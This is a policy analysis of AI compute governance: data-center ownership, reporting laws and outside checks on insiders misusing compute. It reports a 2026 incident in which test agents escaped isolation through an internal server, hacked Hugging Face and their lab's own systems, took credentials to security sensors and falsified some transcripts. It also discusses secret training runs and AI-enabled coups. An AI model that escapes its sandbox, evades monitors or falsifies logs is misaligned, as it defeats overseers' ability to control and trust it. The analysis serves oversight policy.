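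But California's new whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. An engineer who schedules computing jobs and notices a strange one may not qualify. General California labor law would still protect that engineer for reporting a suspected legal violation, but probably not for reporting a danger that broke no rule. The new protections bind frontier developers, so they would also do little for a technician who works for a landlord or contractor, such as Crusoe or Fluidstack.

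### Can the state check what a lab reports?

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) describes the logic of SB 53 as trusting labs to design and disclose their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. The report recommends that California build up its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

Computing records are an obvious way to check what labs report, but SB 53 doesn't require anyone to hand them over. They are also needed to determine whether the law applies to a model, because the threshold is a number of computing operations. A provider's billing records would show whether a customer had rented enough computing to reach that threshold. If the lab administers the servers, it holds the most detailed records itself.

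California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the law's definitions, and must consider how easily someone other than the developer could verify them.

### New York's office and Illinois's auditors

New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same definitions as SB 53 but gives the regulator more control. A lab must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and the state office must agree to any change in the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries. The act has no whistleblower section.

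It also leaves out companies that only host models developed by others. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that these companies are not frontier developers. SpaceX would therefore have duties for Grok, which it trains, but not for the copies of Claude on the servers it rents to Anthropic.

New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement every two years with the names of their major owners and the addresses of their headquarters and each New York office. A developer that doesn't file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The disclosure requirements don't mention data centers. If Anthropic opens its planned site in New York and runs Claude there, it would be operating a model in the state but probably wouldn't have to list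 the site.

New York could change this without a new law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the RAISE Act lets regulators write rules directly, while California relies on recommendations to its legislature. The New York office may consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. A data center rule might fit that wording, though a lab could argue that it goes beyond the act's purpose.

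Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, is the first US law to require independent audits of AI labs' safety practices, according to Dunne (2026). An auditor could be more useful here than a written report, because an auditor can ask to see scheduler logs. The details of the audits will determine whether Illinois's auditors get that kind of access.

### What the EU asks about compute

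The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring labs to disclose how they use their chips. A company that provides a general-purpose model must document the computation used to train it, the training time and the known or estimated energy use, and give this information to the AI Office on request. If training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks. The company must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect both the model and its "physical infrastructure".

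The last duty is unusual because it covers the data center, but it falls on the model's provider even if the provider rents the building. A lab that leases a site would need its landlord's help to comply, for example with locks and guards, and would presumably have to require that help in the lease.

The act is weaker on internal use because its duties for these models mainly concern those a company places on the EU market. Its introductory text excludes a company's own model if it is used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A lab could therefore have a strong argument that a model it kept for its own researchers was exempt. The documentation also describes one model at a time, so it wouldn't show how much of a lab's capacity went to research, customers or an executive's private project.

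Separate EU energy rules require owners and operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report each year on matters such as energy and water use. In the US, comparable duties come mainly from environmental permits, which cover pollution, and, for public companies, from investor disclosures, which cover finances.

### Federal bills and the threat to state laws

Congress has not passed a federal law that replaces the 2023 register, though members proposed several bills in 2026:

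- In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft that would block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- In July, Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, described H.R. 9925 as a possible first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI.
- In September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on a Senate draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. It would also override state laws.

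The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its unfinished bills will lapse.

The White House has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, directed the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court. KPMG wrote that it was not yet clear whether the California, New York and Illinois safety laws would be challenged. A broad federal preemption law could end the internal-use reports required by California's SB 53 without replacing them.

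Federal testing of models has been voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let a government institute test their models before and after release. As announced, the agreements covered the models' abilities and risks. They did not require the labs to report on data centers, and a lab that withdraws faces no statutory penalty.

California is considering much stronger powers. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents recommendations from November for independent checks during training, state authority to order an emergency shutdown, and limits on AI that designs its own successors. None of these is law yet. To order a shutdown at a self-directed site, the state would need to know which buildings were running the model and who could stop it, and current law doesn't require the lab to provide that information.

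### OpenAI's promises to its neighbors

OpenAI has voluntarily offered more information about its sites. On November 5, 2026, two days after voters approved dozens of local limits on AI infrastructure, it published *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*. *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026) lists what the company will share: construction plans and noise projections before building starts, the jobs it expects to create, and annual updates during construction. OpenAI also promised not to use nondisclosure agreements with local officials, except for narrow protections.

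The published commitments don't include disclosing what the chips are used for. OpenAI can still protect "proprietary or competitively sensitive information", which would probably include how it divides its compute. According to Deutscher, OpenAI's policy proposals to lawmakers are about secrecy agreements, electricity costs and power use.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pledge on electricity costs applies to future campuses that it "owns and operates". Read literally, that excludes PORTS-Pike, which SB Energy is to own and operate, and every other large site OpenAI is known to use. OpenAI may have meant the phrase more loosely.

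### Should sites have to report how they are used?

A simple reporting duty could revive the 2023 register and add the names of each site's chip owner, cluster operator and main user. A more demanding one could also require regular figures on how much computing went to training, research and customers.

There is a good case for the simple register, because outsiders miss many sites and often have to guess who runs a cluster. The companies already know these facts, so reporting them would take very little work. With the register, a regulator could add up a lab's capacity across its suppliers, which no single supplier can do, and would know whom to call in an emergency.

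The main objection to a complete list of sites is security, because it would interest spies and saboteurs, especially if it showed where labs keep their best models. But the largest sites are already visible in satellite images and local records, and the government could keep the rest confidential, as California does with internal-use summaries.

Requiring every site to report routinely on use is harder to defend. The split between research and customer use can reveal a lab's plans to its rivals. Anthropic published a rough split in its prospectus, so an annual total may be harmless, but details of individual training runs would be more sensitive. Costs would also rise, because a lab may run thousands of small experiments and many jobs now mix training with inference. A legislature would need to update the categories often, which is one reason AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favors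 mandated transparency over detailed rules for a technology that changes so quickly.

The bigger weakness is that the lab would report on itself. An employee who started an unapproved training run could label it as ordinary research, and the run would not be visible in a quarterly total. If executives were responsible for the run, they might also control what the lab reported.

Both problems are smaller if someone outside the lab keeps part of the record. A law could require the cluster operator to preserve its job and account logs, and the site operator to preserve its power readings. An auditor could then compare them after a warning or at random. At Abilene, the requirement could apply to Oracle and the site's operator. SpaceX runs both the building and the servers for Grok, so an auditor there would need logs that SpaceX's staff couldn't alter, or measuring equipment that someone else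 owned.

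## Does the shift weaken an outside check on a lab's insiders?

Independent records of a lab's computing matter most if the lab's own people might misuse it. Someone who thinks self-directed sites make such misuse easier could argue as follows:

1. An insider could gain money or power by secretly using a model that the lab hasn't released.
2. Serious misuse would take a lot of compute.
3. An independent company that owned the compute could notice the misuse or refuse to serve it.
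4. Self-directed sites remove that company.
5. The labs therefore lose an outside check on their insiders.

The claim that insiders could gain is fairly well supported. The claims about the owner are weaker, because there is little evidence that owners have ever looked for this kind of misuse, and most self-directed sites still have an outside owner.

### What an insider could gain

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes the most extreme version of the threat. A coup normally needs many people to cooperate, and soldiers or officials can refuse. Sufficiently advanced AI could do their work instead. The leaders of an AI lab could build models that are secretly loyal to them, or keep for themselves a model far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion or hacking.

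The paper is about AI that is more broadly capable than people, and there is no public evidence that a lab insider has tried anything like this. But an insider could do serious harm with much less capable AI, for example by using it to break into a rival's systems.

Labs keep stronger models to themselves. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes charts Anthropic published in December that include three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. OpenAI's equivalent chart also includes an unreleased model from November.

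Sometimes very few people can use such a model. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Only a small number of OpenAI staff used the main model involved, for research, and OpenAI was testing it without the safeguards it applies to its products.

An insider's advantage would be smaller if other labs had models of similar strength, or if the lab soon released its own model. Davidson and his coauthors recommend sharing the most capable systems with several independent parties, partly for this reason. They also recommend that labs enforce rules against misuse and audit models for secret loyalties. None of these measures depends on who owns the data center.

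A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that misuse by insiders is linked to the problem of AI systems that act against human wishes. Somebody who staged a coup with AI would have to trust the AI to seize power, and couldn't easily have people supervise it at the same time, so a misaligned system could take power for itself. If that is right, a check on insiders would also reduce the risk from the models.

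### How much compute it would take

Suppose that an insider wanted to train a new model in secret, using 10²⁶ operations. An H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, or roughly 40 percent of its peak speed at 16-bit arithmetic. The run would need:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

Epoch AI's estimates of Abilene's capacity give these times:

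| Part of Abilene | H100-equivalents | IT power | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole site | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 2.8 days | 7 hours |
| One building | 127,000 | 103 MW | 23 days | 2.3 days |
| 5 percent of the site | 51,000 | 41 MW | 57 days | 6 days |

The earlier estimate of 40 hours for the whole site assumed faster 8-bit arithmetic.

Using all of Abilene for three days would disrupt so much other work that many people at OpenAI would notice. Using 5 percent for two months would be less conspicuous. If OpenAI has 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026, as some forecasts suggest, 41 megawatts is less than 1 percent of its capacity. At about $1.70 an hour for each H100-equivalent, the run would cost around $118 million, compared with the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026.

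A strong model may need even less. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that training most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that this includes the training after the initial stage, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. A reply there points out that the largest models, such as Fable, could have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

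McCandlish also said Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In his view, the 10²⁶ threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. That would imply OpenAI's research model was below that threshold, but he acknowledged that Anthropic can't see other developers' training data.

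These figures are for training a model from scratch. An insider who misused a model the lab had already trained would need far less compute. About 1,200 agents took part in the July incident. If each had kept one H100 fully busy, they would have used about 0.1 percent of Abilene and 1 megawatt of power. This estimate is rough because one chip can serve several agents and a large model may need several chips. But it suggests the argument is wrong to assume that serious misuse always needs a lot of compute. An outside owner has a reasonable chance of noticing a large training run, but a much smaller chance of noticing harmful use of an existing model.

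### Who could see the training run

The cluster operator is best placed to see a run on 51,000 chips. The table shows how roles would likely be divided at each site for a run of that size.

| Arrangement | Who could see the job itself | What an outside owner or operator could see |
|---|---|---|
| On-demand cloud | The cloud company, if it runs the scheduler | The job's size and duration |
| Abilene | Oracle or OpenAI, depending on who administers the servers | Oracle: probably network traffic and chip health |
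| PORTS-Pike, when built | Probably OpenAI | SB Energy: power and cooling, of which the run would be about 0.5 percent |
| Anthropic Direct | Probably Anthropic | The site operator: power and cooling |
| Colossus 2, Grok's part | SpaceX | No outside owner |
| Colossus 2, Anthropic's part | SpaceX or Anthropic, depending on who runs the scheduler | SpaceX: at least power and cooling |

Even a cloud company that saw an unapproved training run would have little reason to be suspicious, because the labs train models all the time. It could recognize the run as unapproved only if the lab gave it a list of approved runs or an employee told it something was wrong.

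### Would an outside owner look, or object?

The argument depends on the labs once having had hosts who watched for misuse. There is no public record of Amazon, Google or Microsoft stopping a frontier lab's work because of what its insiders were doing. That is weak evidence that the hosts weren't watching, since a host could have raised a concern privately, or there may have been no serious misuse. But cloud companies collect telemetry mainly to bill customers and fix machines. Even if a host doesn't check for misuse, it may keep records that help an investigator later.

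Microsoft, Amazon and Google also own stakes in the labs they host. A large shareholder has a reason to prevent a disaster at the lab, but it may prefer speaking privately with the chief executive to publicly suspending service. A private conversation wouldn't help if the chief executive were responsible.

On the other hand, a hyperscaler could survive the loss of a lab's business. Newer hosts such as Fluidstack and SB Energy depend so heavily on one lab that they would risk their own future by accusing it of misconduct. But they have no rival model to promote, so outsiders would have less reason to suspect their motives than a hyperscaler's.

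SpaceX, by contrast, competes with Anthropic and would benefit from a scandal at its tenant, so it may have the strongest motive of any host to look for one. But an accusation from Musk's company would be hard to separate from the rivalry.

Refusing service would also have a limited effect. OpenAI and Anthropic each rent from several companies, according to Epoch AI, so an insider who lost access to one site might still have others. A refusal would have mattered more in early 2024, when OpenAI ran on Microsoft's cloud alone.

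### What the July 2026 incident suggests

The Hugging Face incident is the best public evidence of who notices when something goes wrong inside a lab. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and no employee set out to attack anyone. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they used Artifactory, an internal server that supplies software packages, to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

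In late June, the agents took administrator control of Artifactory. They broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13 and then turned back to OpenAI's own systems. On July 19, they gained full administrator access to a research cluster that supported the agents' virtual machines, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI's technical report describes several earlier warnings:

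| Date | Who noticed | What they noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Leaders of the July response didn't know about the board or understand its significance |
| June 27 | OpenAI's security tool | Agents scanning the research network | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI's monitoring systems | An outage, then signs of an administrator-level break-in | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed the tests on July 7 |
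| July 16 | Hugging Face | A break-in to its own systems | It published a notice, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer the next day |
| July 19 | OpenAI's security tool | Unusual activity by Artifactory accounts | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face | The same stolen credentials in both investigations | OpenAI connected the two incidents |

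OpenAI says an alert from its own security tool led it to the agents, and it doesn't credit any compute host. But the affected systems included a managed service in what OpenAI calls its "public cloud environment", so at least one outside cloud company, which OpenAI doesn't name, was involved.

The agents also took over a customer's application on Modal, another cloud company, and used it to attack Hugging Face. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. OpenAI doesn't say in its report that Modal noticed the activity while it was happening.

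The host may have seen something that OpenAI did not report, but it had little reason to notice, because the agents were using its customer's accounts and machines. The company that owned the AI chips, if it was a different one, would probably have seen only a lab running its models. OpenAI had outside hosts throughout, and there is no sign that any of them raised an alarm.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the outsider that discovered the break-in. It did so independently and published its notice three days before OpenAI's decisive alert. Its information then helped OpenAI work out what had happened. Victims can therefore be a check on misuse that reaches other companies' computers, but they can't detect a secret training run or a plan that hasn't yet harmed anyone.

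An insider could be harder to catch than these agents were. The agents set off alarms largely because they had to break into systems that an executive or senior engineer may already have permission to use. The incident is therefore stronger evidence of lax monitoring by outside hosts than of a lab's ability to catch an insider through its own monitoring.

OpenAI is also the main source on who detected the July 19 break-in. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the attack on Hugging Face, but the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure was outside its scope.

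### Where the outside owner really disappears

Of the sites covered here, only SpaceX's have the same company as owner, operator and user, and only for its own work on Grok.

OpenAI and Anthropic have not shifted as far. Other companies own the buildings at PORTS-Pike and the Anthropic Direct sites, so somebody outside the lab can still end a lease or cut the power after a breach. But the labs probably take over administering the servers there, which gives them the best record of who ran what on them.

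The shift therefore affects an outsider's ability to know when to stop a lab more than the outsider's power to do so. It would also mostly remove a potential check, since Microsoft or Amazon could have kept independent records of a lab's jobs and given them to an investigator, even if neither did. A lab that runs its own scheduler has to create that outside record deliberately.

### What could replace it

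The quickest substitute is better monitoring inside the lab. After the July incident, OpenAI expanded its use of automated monitors that read a model's reasoning and actions. The monitors alert staff to signs of problems such as data theft or sabotage, and staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

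OpenAI designed these monitors to catch misbehaving models, though they might also catch a person who told a model to do something similar. They would be less useful against an executive who could order staff to ignore an alert. In June, OpenAI's tool raised an alert, but the people who responded let the test continue.

The records also have to be trustworthy. On July 19, the agents obtained credentials for sensors belonging to the security tool itself. In about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts, while OpenAI wrote that no attempt it observed had affected the logs that reach its graders and monitors. The two statements may refer to different records. Either way, a copy of the logs that neither the models nor the lab's managers can change would be more useful to an investigator.

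A lab could also require a second team to approve any job of more than, say, 10,000 chip-days, so that nobody could start a large run alone. The training run in the example is nearly 300 times that size. Even if all 1,200 of the July agents had each used one H100 for six days, they would have used 7,200 chip-days, which is below the limit. Smaller jobs on the most capable models would need a separate rule on who may use those models and for what.

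Splitting authority between two teams works only if the second team can refuse the first. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that makes recommendations to leadership, and a committee of its foundation's board that oversees safety and security. A board committee could be a real obstacle to a chief executive if it received the compute records directly. At SpaceX, Musk can choose the whole board, so an internal rule would do little to restrain him.

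Employees may be the most practical check on a large secret run, because somebody has to prepare the data, replace failed machines and explain why 51,000 chips are unavailable for other projects. But California's new whistleblower protections leave out many of these people, and a report has to reach somebody who will act on it, which didn't happen for the team that noticed the message board in May. This check may also weaken as AI takes over more of a lab's research, because fewer people will know what each computing job is for. Davidson and his coauthors describe a larger version of this problem, in which a leader no longer needs other people's cooperation.

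Outside auditors would not depend on the lab for their jobs. OpenAI's handling of the July incident is an encouraging but limited example. It brought in two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They took no payment, but they spent only six days at OpenAI, which could remove nonpublic information from their report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13.

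A commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called these terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted access and editorial independence like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. METR has itself argued for deeper investigations into the causes of such incidents and says these investigations could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

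In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans a more permanent arrangement, with embedded evaluators from several outside organizations. They would have access to systems and data comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and would report incidents and monitor measures such as how Anthropic divides its compute. This could give outsiders a better view than any cloud company has had, if Anthropic carries it out and can't easily remove evaluators who find something embarrassing. The evaluators would need records of individual jobs and who approved them, because a secret run could be too small a part of total research compute to show up in that figure.

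Contracts could make such access harder to withdraw. A lease or cloud agreement could require the cluster operator to keep its job records for several years and send them to an independent auditor every month. The site operator would send its power readings separately. The auditor could compare both with the lab's list of approved projects, ask about differences, and tell the host only if a serious breach justified suspending service. SpaceX would not have to see Anthropic's job records, and SB Energy would not have to judge what a training run was for.

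A small host that depends on one tenant is unlikely to insist on these terms. Nvidia, Google or a large lender would have more leverage before committing money, but they would have to accept some delay and perhaps the loss of a deal. The lab would also want strict limits on what the auditor could disclose.

Grok has no landlord or cloud company to write such a term into its contract. SpaceX could volunteer for an audit, its lenders could demand one, or a law could require one.
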